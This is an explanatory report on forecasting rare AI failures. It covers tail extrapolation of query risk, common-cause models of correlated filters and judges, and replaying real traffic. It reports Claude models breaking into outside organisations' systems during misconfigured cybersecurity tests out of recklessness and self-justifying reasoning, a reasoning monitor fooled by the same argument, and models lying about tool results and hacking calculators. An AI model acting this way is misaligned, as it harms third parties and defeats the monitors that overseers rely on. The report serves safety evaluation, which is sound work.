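Suppose the developer in the running example measures the query risks of all 10,000 prompts. The ten highest belong to one family and run from 0.8% to 1%. They are so close together that the line is almost flat, and extending it gives a forecast of only 1.5% for the risk of the one-in-a-million query. But suppose another kind of query makes up 0.1% of the traffic and fails half the time. The true risk of the one-in-a-million query is then at least 50%, but a test with 100 families has a 90% chance of missing this kind of query. If it does, the developer has no sign that the forecast is wrong, because the ten points lie neatly on a line.

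The forecast can also be too high, because the line climbs too fast if the prompts in the riskiest family happen to vary a lot.

One remedy is to keep only the highest score from each family and fit the line to the ten highest of those. The points would then come from ten families, and the forecast would be for the worst of a set of new families instead of new queries. The drawback is that the data would extend less far into the tail, because the 100 families cover only the one-in-100 family, whereas the 10,000 prompts seemed to cover the one-in-10,000 query.

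Jones and colleagues did not test this problem. They made separate forecasts for each substance, and the same model, following the same instructions, generated both the test and deployment queries for that substance. In effect, each forecast extrapolated from some members of a family to many more from the same family. The results are good evidence that this can work, but they don't show whether risks measured on 18 substances would predict the worst query about a nineteenth.

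### A forecast for unseen queries

Angell and colleagues make a related forecast from their estimates of query risk, and describe it as predicting the worst case on unseen queries. They want the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above a threshold t. Let F(t) be the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most t. Their forecast is

1 − F(t)^n

They cite extreme value theory but don't fit a tail. They take F directly from the evaluation queries, so the forecast assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest one they measured. Raising F to the power n multiplies the same probability once for each query, which is correct only if the queries are independent.

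They tested the forecast on Grok-3's rewordings of 309 harmful requests, 25 for each request. They put a random 30% in the evaluation set and the other 70% in the deployment set, and report that the forecast was reliable at different thresholds. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions keeping the rewordings of a request together. An ordinary random split would put an average of seven or eight rewordings of each request in the evaluation set. The chance that a particular request has none there would be 0.7²⁵, about one in 7,500, so every request would almost certainly appear in both sets.

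The "unseen" queries are therefore new wordings of requests the researchers had already measured in other wordings. The result is still useful because rewording can greatly change a query's risk, but it provides little evidence about new requests.

A stricter test would keep all rewordings of a request together, in either the evaluation set or the deployment set. Suppose only three of the 309 requests have rewordings above some high threshold, with five such rewordings each. An evaluation set of 93 whole requests would miss all three about 34% of the time, and the forecast would then be zero. With a random split of individual rewordings, the evaluation set would miss all 15 only about 0.5% of the time. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, so the experiment involved very little extrapolation.

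The formula's independence assumption biases the forecast in the opposite direction. If risky queries arrive in bunches, the exponent should be θn instead of n, and the formula overstates the chance of seeing at least one. A developer can't rely on the two errors cancelling, because the first depends on which families the test lacks and the second on how much risky queries bunch together.

### When extrapolation fails

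Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into noise in the ranking of the top scores, curvature in the tail, and kinds of input missing from the test. Only missing kinds of input always lower the forecast. In an example they constructed, a model has to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password make up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

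Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on prompts that real people had written. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and its compilers had marked them as toxic. The query risk was the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

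These results suggest that developers should not count on forecasts being too high, as most of Jones and colleagues' were. Their queries came from a generator with fixed instructions, whereas real prompts cover many subjects and styles, and a small sample may easily miss the riskiest kind. The evidence is limited, though, because an offensive first word is a mild failure and the natural prompts all came from one collection.

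The forecast is too high when the tail has an upper limit. Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks a random 99% of harmful answers. No query's risk can then exceed 1%, but the line in the worked example passes 1% before it reaches the one-in-100,000 query and keeps rising. The upper limit may not be visible in the test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four measures on WildChat, including message toxicity and answer length, and found that each tail thinned out faster near its upper end, beyond the range that a typical test set reached. The forecast is too low when the tail is heavier than the line implies.

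An easy way to check the fit is to change the number of scores it uses. If the tail is straight, using the top 50 instead of the top ten should reduce the noise without moving the forecast much, so a large shift suggests that the tail bends or that it mixes different kinds of query. A more flexible curve, such as a generalised Pareto distribution, can correct for some bending, but it cannot account for a family of queries that is missing from the test. The forecast can also fail if the mix of queries changes after release, even when the change is too small to notice in ordinary queries.

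Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. In the password example, this training reduced the squared error of forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 on the WildChat prompts and improved forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets.

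The training needs a deployment-sized collection of scored prompts, so it helps most when a developer has to make many forecasts of the same kind. It can also teach the model to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer, in a part the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer answers per model and found no leaks from the trained models, compared with 388 from the original. They tested the trained models only on new sets of the kinds of prompt used in training, so the results do not show that the training would make an unfamiliar kind of failure easier to forecast.

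## Common-cause models: when copies and safeguards fail together

The methods so far estimate how often the model fails. Most deployed models also have safeguards, such as a filter that reads each answer before the user does. A developer who can't show that the model is safe enough may hope to show that the system is. Suppose the model in the running example drafts a harmful answer to one query in 1,000, or 1,000 a day. Two filters check every draft, and each misses one harmful draft in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both filters miss the same harmful draft one time in a million, and a harmful answer reaches a user about once every 2.7 years.

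This calculation assumes that the two filters miss independently, so a harmful draft that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the same trick fools both, the second filter gives no protection against it. A developer can measure each filter's miss rate with some tens of thousands of harmful drafts, but those two measurements don't support the one-in-a-million figure unless the independence assumption holds.

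A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail together. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, note that such failures have been considered among the main causes of breakdowns in redundant systems since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American analysis of nuclear plants.

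### The beta factor

The simplest model divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that makes all the components fail at once, and the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two filters misses with probability p = 0.001, and a fraction β = 0.05 of those misses come from a shared cause. The shared cause then produces 50 joint failures per million cases and independent misses produce 0.9, for a total of about 51. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between the two filters' misses.

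Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI systems that check other AI systems. They report that the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of about 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. They infer a β near 0.46 for AI models from different companies and assume 0.90 for a checker from the same family as the model it checks.

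| β | Harmful drafts that both filters miss, per million | At 1,000 harmful drafts a day, one gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 2.7 years |
| 0.005 | 6 | 5.5 months |
| 0.05 | 51 | 20 days |
| 0.46 | 460 | 2 days |
| 0.90 | 900 | 1 day |

Even at the top of the engineering range, the simple product understates the joint failure rate by a factor of 51. Once β is larger than p, the shared cause produces most joint failures, and this changes which improvements are worth making. Halving both filters' miss rates would cut joint failures to a quarter if the filters were independent, but at β = 0.05 it only halves them. Adding a third filter with the same weakness reduces joint failures from 51 in a million to 50.

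Ghanem and Al-Bander prove in general that, however many reviewers share the same components, the chance that all of them miss a fault never falls below the common-cause part of each reviewer's miss rate. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and β is 0.46, that minimum is 4.6%. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1% of faults.

### Failures that spread to some components

The beta-factor model allows only single failures and total ones. With two filters nothing lies in between, but with four a shared cause may defeat two and leave the others working. The alpha-factor model covers these cases. It describes k components by the numbers α₁ to αₖ, where αⱼ is the share of failure events in which exactly j components fail. If each component fails at rate r, all k fail together at the rate

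r × kαₖ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + kαₖ)

Engineers usually know r well because they have many records of single components failing, but they know much less about the alphas. Troffaes and colleagues use an example from Kelly and Atwood, in which a system with four components has had 36 failure events. Only one component failed in 35 of them, and two failed in the other.

No event involved all four components, so the raw data give a total failure rate of zero, which is no more credible than a zero rate estimated from a test with no failures. A beta-factor model would overestimate the rate, because it would treat every shared failure as a failure of all four. Two of the 37 component failures were shared, so β would be 5.4%.

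A Bayesian analyst has to fill the gap with a prior. With a prior based on an engineer's expectations and worth about ten events, the estimate of α₄ is 0.1%. With a uniform prior worth four events, it is 2.5%. This means that about 0.4% of each component's failures are part of a total failure under the first prior, and about 8.5% under the second. If four filters each miss one harmful draft in 1,000, a harmful answer would get through about every eight months under the first prior and every 12 days under the second. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Troffaes and colleagues call this much variation "somewhat alarming" and recommend calculating with a set of priors and reporting the range of results.

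Shock models describe how joint failures arise. In the Marshall–Olkin model, random shocks arrive over time, and each kind of shock destroys a particular set of components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) names two special cases that safety analysts use. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock gives each component the same chance of failing, independently of the others. The other case is a lethal shock, which makes every component fail.

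A newly published jailbreak is an example of a shock. Suppose it gives each of four filters a 30% chance of failing. All four fail 0.8% of the time, and all four hold 24% of the time, in which case the developer may never learn that the shock happened. If the jailbreak gives each filter a 90% chance of failing, all four fail 66% of the time. A developer who has seen only weak shocks therefore has little idea what a strong one would do. The alphas measured from past events are averages over past shocks, and a different kind of attack would have different alphas.

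### Inputs that are hard for every version

Two safeguards can fail together even if they have no part in common. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the versions would not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on a random input with probability

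average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their average failure probability. When some inputs are harder than others, the true probability is higher, because the variance in failure probability across inputs is added to that square. This holds even if the teams that built the versions never spoke to each other.

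Suppose that 1% of harmful drafts are hard to recognise. Filters miss 10% of these and none of the others, so each filter misses one harmful draft in 1,000 overall, as before. Two filters both miss 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 in a million, which is a hundred times the figure under independence. A beta-factor model with β just under 0.1 gives the same result for two filters, but the models disagree about adding more:

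| Number of filters | Missed by all, per million: beta-factor model | Missed by all, per million: hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 1 |

A third filter has a good chance of catching drafts that two filters have missed if those drafts are merely hard to catch, but no chance if all the filters share a blind spot for them. A developer can't use measurements on pairs of filters to tell which situation applies.

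Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The probability that both versions fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance between the two patterns. If each filter has its own hard 1% of drafts and the two sets are statistically independent, the joint miss rate falls back to one in a million. If the sets never overlap, it is zero. Two mediocre filters with different weaknesses can therefore miss the same draft less often than two good filters that share a weakness.

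Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence predicts, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

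The same formula applies to copies of one AI model, with query risk in place of θ. Suppose a developer has a second copy answer each query and compares the two answers. If every query has a risk of one in 1,000, both copies fail on one query in a million. If one query in 1,000 always produces a failure, both copies fail on one in 1,000, and the second adds no protection. The large differences in query risk that Angell and colleagues measured suggest that real models are far from the first case. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider AI systems strictly worse off than the student programs, because systems built on one foundation model share components from the start, while the students happened to make mistakes on the same inputs.

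### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Using models from different companies is the obvious way to avoid shared weaknesses. Several studies have measured how much those weaknesses differ, mostly by comparing the models' wrong answers on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The comparison has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement beyond chance, and counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models favour the same wrong option. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 for complete agreement. Among models available in early 2025, more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

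Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 candidate models. Each judge gave higher scores to candidates whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the candidates' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the same test and the Qwen model scored 41%. A developer who picks the judge that gives their model the highest scores may be picking one that makes the same mistakes as the model.

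Models can make correlated errors without shared ancestry. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), researchers at insurance companies, trained several kinds of model on the same Californian housing data. Every pair made positively correlated errors, even a linear regression and a neural network. When they trained language models from different developers on one set of financial news, correlations were more widespread than among their image classifiers. These models were small by current standards.

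A developer with three or more safeguards needs to know more than how often each one fails and how correlated each pair is. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the error rates of individual models and the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of the models fail together. For example, suppose three filters each miss half of all drafts, and any two of them miss independently of each other. This is true in each of the following cases, but the rate at which all three miss the same draft differs. If all three filters are independent, they all miss one draft in eight. If the number of filters that miss a draft is always odd, they all miss one in four, and if that number is always even, they never all miss the same draft.

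Chen then measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers, from the leading models of mid-2026 down to small open ones. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong, a joint failure rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%, or about seven problems. The prediction was right by construction for two models, but it fell steadily further short as Chen added more.

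The best single model got about 54 problems wrong, and nearly a third of those, 17, were problems that every other model also got wrong. Some of the 17 may be due to errors in the answer key, which would make every model that solved the problem appear to fail. With so few problems, a handful of such errors would account for much of the gap.

Shared failure depended heavily on the question format. On a multiple-choice science test, GPQA-Diamond, Chen found no question out of 130 that all 52 models got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will nearly always pick the right answer by luck. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same test, all of them failed the same 10 out of 79. On hard programming problems, where guessing doesn't work either, all 18 models failed the same 5 out of 63.

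### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking one judge several times adds little, because its verdicts on the same answer are strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on its main benchmark. At a correlation of 0.50, even an unlimited number of repeats gives no more information than two independent ratings. At the median correlation across all the study's settings, an analyst who treated ten repeats as independent would report a standard error too small by a factor of 2.7.

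Using different models as judges helps more than using copies of one model, but less than the number of judges suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten open models was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

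The β of 0.46 comes from a similar panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded 2.18 to two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44, and assumed that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. The beta-factor formula then gives a β of 0.46. Without the rounding, β would be about 0.42.

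The 10% error rate is an assumption, and the judges seem to have been wrong far more often. If their errors had been independent, two to four of the nine would typically have erred on an item, which implies an error rate of about a third. At that rate, a β of 0.46 would make all nine wrong on at least 15% of items. All nine were actually wrong on 5.1% of items, which corresponds to a β of about 0.15. Most of the shared errors must have involved only some of the judges, which the beta-factor model can't represent.

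Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the correlation sets only an upper limit on the common-cause part. They compare the beta-factor model with one in which some faults are just harder to catch than others, with both models matched to the same miss rate and pairwise correlation. The share of faults that all nine reviewers on a panel would miss is 4.6% in the beta-factor model and 0.9% in the other. For a large panel, 0.46 is therefore best read as the pessimistic end of a wide range. Even 0.15 is three times the top of the engineering range.

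How much this matters depends on how the judges are used. Suppose nine such judges check the running example's test, and one objection is enough to flag an answer. They miss at most 4.6% of failures, so the zero-failure bound rises only from 300 failures a day to about 314. If the same judges instead filter 1,000 harmful drafts a day in deployment, between 9 and 46 get through daily, compared with one every 2,700 years if the judges were independent.

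### From wrong answers to catastrophic ones

These correlations describe ordinary mistakes, and there are several reasons why catastrophic failures might cluster differently.

Models get a mathematics problem wrong because they lack the ability to solve it. To give useful help with a weapon, a model must have the ability and also fail to refuse. Refusals come mainly from safety training, which each company does in its own way, so models that make the same mistakes in mathematics could fail to refuse quite different harmful requests. But the companies may also train on similar examples of harmful requests, in which case their models would fail to refuse the same ones. A filter's misses are closer to ordinary mistakes, because recognising a harmful answer depends on ability, so the accuracy data are probably a better guide to filters than to the models whose answers they check.

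The error rates also differ greatly. A β measured where reviewers miss 10% of cases is a poor guide to β where they miss 0.1%, because β depends on which mistakes the developer has removed. Suppose 4.6 of the ten percentage points are shared misses and 5.4 are separate. Removing only the separate misses would cut each reviewer's miss rate by about half and raise β to 1, while removing only the shared ones would lower β to zero. Separate misses are the easiest for developers to find and fix, because another reviewer catches them, so β may well rise as safeguards improve.

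All the studies used fixed questions, but an attacker trying to get past two filters will keep changing a prompt until both miss it. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect that a hidden instruction able to hijack one model will also tend to deceive a monitor from the same family. Because an attacker doesn't sample harmful drafts at random and needs only one that gets through, the average joint miss rate matters less than whether such an input exists and how long it takes to find.

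### Counting events by cause

Real incidents provide more direct evidence than examinations, but one cause can appear many times in an incident log. To sort the log, an analyst lists the conditions necessary for each event, identifies the single repair that would have prevented it, and groups events that share the same repair. The analyst then counts how many components failed in each group to get the inputs for the alpha-factor model.

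Some incidents at Anthropic show how much the count depends on this sorting. In 2026 the company found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs and four models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

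All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The July account attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The four incidents therefore have one cause under the single-repair rule.

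The failure of operational security was not sufficient to cause the incidents, since a model also had to attack the systems it could reach. The September assessment identifies two recurring problems in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Both appeared to different degrees in different incidents. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the same three causes, one of operational security and two of alignment. These causes acted together in the four incidents, and the failure of operational security was necessary every time.

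The choice of unit greatly affects what the incidents can show about future rates. The intervals below treat whatever is counted as independent events:

| Unit | Count | 95% interval for the expected number in a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| Incidents | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Misconfigurations | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

An analyst who counts runs would think they knew the rate to within a factor of about five. Only the bottom row defensibly measures how often such a gap in the test set-up arises, and its upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 220.

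An event can be new evidence about one cause of failure but not another. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The incident does not add to the count of misconfigurations, but it shows that the problems in the model's behaviour can do damage without one. Repairing the test environments would therefore not have removed those problems.

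Counting incidents by company can also mislead. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all broken into outside organisations in tests with the same firm, Irregular. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents are therefore not independent evidence of how often AI companies lose control of a test.

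The list of causes also changed during the investigation. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. An analyst working from the July account would have recorded the misconfiguration and missed the other two causes.

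In shock-model terms, the misconfiguration was a shock. To find out how likely each model is to fail when a shock occurs, Anthropic simulated one incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Runs exposed to the same shock would therefore often fail together, although Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

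The investigation also found that a model and its safeguard could fail from a common cause. Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's faulty argument that the environment was simulated. The same argument would have overcome both the model's own caution and the monitor. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions would not have seen that argument.

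### Where β can come from

None of these models gives a value for β, so an engineer has to estimate it from observed joint failures or judge it from the design. For catastrophic failures, there is little evidence for either.

Observing joint failures directly requires a very large test. If two filters each miss one harmful draft in 1,000 and β is 0.05, a developer needs about 59,000 harmful drafts for a 95% chance of seeing both filters miss the same one. Showing that the joint miss rate is below one in a million requires 3 million harmful drafts with no joint miss.

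In an easier test, the developer collects harmful drafts that got past one filter and runs them through the other. The second filter misses about 0.1% of them if the filters are independent, about 5% if β is 0.05, and about 46% if β is 0.46. If the second filter catches all 60 of 60 such drafts, the rule of three puts β below about 0.05 at 95% confidence. Finding those 60 would take about 60,000 randomly sampled harmful drafts, but a red team could find them faster.

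The 60 drafts have to be independent, so 60 rewordings of one jailbreak count as little more than one draft. They must also resemble the drafts that get past the filter in real use. A red team finds only the kinds of misses it thinks to look for, and β could be quite different for the others. With three or more safeguards, the developer has to run the drafts through all of them, because results for pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together.

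Where data are lacking, analysts have to set β by judgement. Industrial engineers use a checklist under IEC 61508 that assigns β according to features of the design. Nobody has calibrated such a checklist for AI safeguards. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grades based on how much two systems have in common, such as the model family, software tools and hosting, but they acknowledge that they chose the β for most grades themselves. Their main estimate is that an internal audit by a second agent of the same family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This estimate ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary β between 0.80 and 0.95 and the chance that the audit team reports what it finds between 40% and 80%.

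A list of shared components can also make filters look more independent than they are. Two filters may come from different companies, use different models and run on different machines, but still have learned from the same public examples of harmful text. Most companies don't publish their training data, so a developer who buys a filter usually can't check. In such cases, Ghanem and Al-Bander treat unknown origins as shared.

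## From test prompts to real traffic and the next model version

The running example assumed that the 10,000 test prompts are a fair sample of deployment traffic. Most test sets are not, because someone wrote or chose the prompts to provoke failures. Even a fair sample goes out of date when users start asking different things or the developer releases a new model version.

### When the mix of traffic changes

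Let w₁ to wₖ be the shares of traffic in the k tested families, and r₁ to rₖ the failure rates in those families. Let w₀ be the share in families that the test never covered, and r₀ their failure rate. Then

failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ + w₀r₀

The test gives information about r₁ to rₖ, and traffic logs give information about the shares. Neither gives r₀.

If only the shares of the tested families change, and no family's share more than doubles, the overall failure rate can't more than double, so a bound of 300 failures a day becomes 600. With 100 equally common families, the worst case is that all the traffic moves to one of them. The bound then rises a hundredfold to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day, which is the bound that 100 clean prompts from that family would give on their own.

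No such multiplier exists for families outside the test, because their weight in the test was zero and any traffic that moves to them is an infinite relative increase.

### How much traffic the test has missed

Suppose the developer randomly samples 10,000 queries from a traffic log, sorts them into families and writes test prompts for every family found. The sample will miss some rare families. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives their combined share of traffic as the number of families seen exactly once divided by the number of queries sampled. If 200 families appear once, the missed families make up about 200/10,000, or 2%, of traffic.

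To see why, we can remove each query from the log in turn and check whether its family appears among the other 9,999. It doesn't for 200 of the queries, so a new query should have about a 2% chance of belonging to a family missing from the log. If another 100 families appear twice, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose also that the developer writes 10,000 prompts in proportion to the logged traffic, that they are as good as random draws from their families, and that none fails. The bound for the tested 98% of traffic is then 0.03%, or 294 failures a day. The total depends on what the developer assumes about the other 20,000 queries a day:

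| Failure rate in the unseen families | Failures a day in unseen families | Total bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the bound for tested families | 6 | 300 |
| Ten times as high | 60 | 354 |
| A hundred times as high | 600 | 894 |
| Every query fails | 20,000 | 20,294 |

Without evidence about the unseen families, only the bottom row is a true upper bound. To bring the unseen part of that row below one failure a day, the unseen share would have to be under one in a million, which is unachievable for a general-purpose chatbot. The estimated unseen share also depends on how finely the developer divides the traffic. If every query counted as its own family, every family in the log would appear only once, and the estimate would be 100%.

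Running the model on the logged queries would work much better. If 10,000 independent random queries produce no failures, the rule of three limits the overall failure rate to 0.03%, including failures in unseen families. This limit can cover unseen families because the 200 queries from families seen once show what rare families are like. If none of the 200 fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate among rare families below 1.5%, and 1.5% of 2% is 0.03%. The total in the table is large because it is based on written queries instead of real ones, and written queries can only cover families the writer knows about.

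### Benchmarks and real conversations

Kaur treats representative inputs as a condition separate from sample size, so a larger test can't compensate for the wrong prompts. A further condition is that the model must pass because it has a general safety property, not because it has learned to pass that test.

OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are closer to real traffic than invented ones, but they can still be a poor guide to it. In the data that Williams and colleagues published, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had no failures on the prompts about extremism. In real traffic, extremist content appeared in 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8 of every 100,000 turns, respectively. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.0% on the prompts, but its rate in traffic rose to 4.6 per 100,000, or 46 a day at a million queries a day. Zero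 failures in a few hundred or a few thousand prompts is consistent with rates this low, but the prompt results didn't show that the rate was changing.

The failure rate on test prompts can also move in the opposite direction from the rate in real traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4 had no failures on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. From that result, a formula fitted to earlier versions forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns in traffic, but the actual rate was 11.4.

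### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tests a new model on recent traffic instead of written prompts. The researchers pick a random user message from a conversation with the old model, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real traffic, so anyone with access to that traffic can check the simulation's forecasts.

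Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or misstating what a tool returned, and awareness of being tested. The traffic came to about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each of three earlier versions.

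OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which means that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
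| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. For the last two behaviours, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the replay.

The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of the 27 comparable cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the disallowed-content cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the replay was right in 12 of 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven. This 92% is the most impressive published figure, but a developer can't select those cases before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change that much.

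Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that the replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change. The results did not support it. The replay was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, so it seems most useful when a new version differs a lot from the old one. The final forecasts came from a pipeline that the team improved after GPT-5.4's release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes.

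Most of the large errors came from the replay environment. Results differed from GPT-5.4's real traffic even when the researchers replayed its own conversations with the same model. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. This is encouraging because engineers can fix an unrealistic environment more easily than predict what users will ask next.

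Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because their actions can change files and services outside the conversation. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. Guessing would lead it to pick the simulated session 50% of the time, but at first it did so only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

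Outside testers rarely have a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Replaying WildChat was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Rare and unfamiliar failures in the replay

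Once someone has described a behaviour, a grader can measure it at a lower rate than an audit would need to discover it. OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages applies to measurement. Williams and colleagues calculated a limit of about one in 35,000, or 29 a day, for discovering unknown kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4's traffic.

They assumed that the audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To have 95% confidence of missing none of them, the chance of missing each one must be at most 0.5%. A kind expected to occur 20 times in 700,000 conversations, or once in 35,000, has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. All ten kinds could occur at just below that rate and go unnoticed, together causing almost 290 events a day.

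The assumption about the audit is the weakest part of this calculation. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That was one fairly common behaviour, and the graders could read the model's reasoning. Graders could miss similar behaviour in a future model whose reasoning is less revealing.

Catastrophic failures are probably much rarer. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also contain few requests for things a new version can do but its predecessor couldn't, and more replays of those conversations won't help. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

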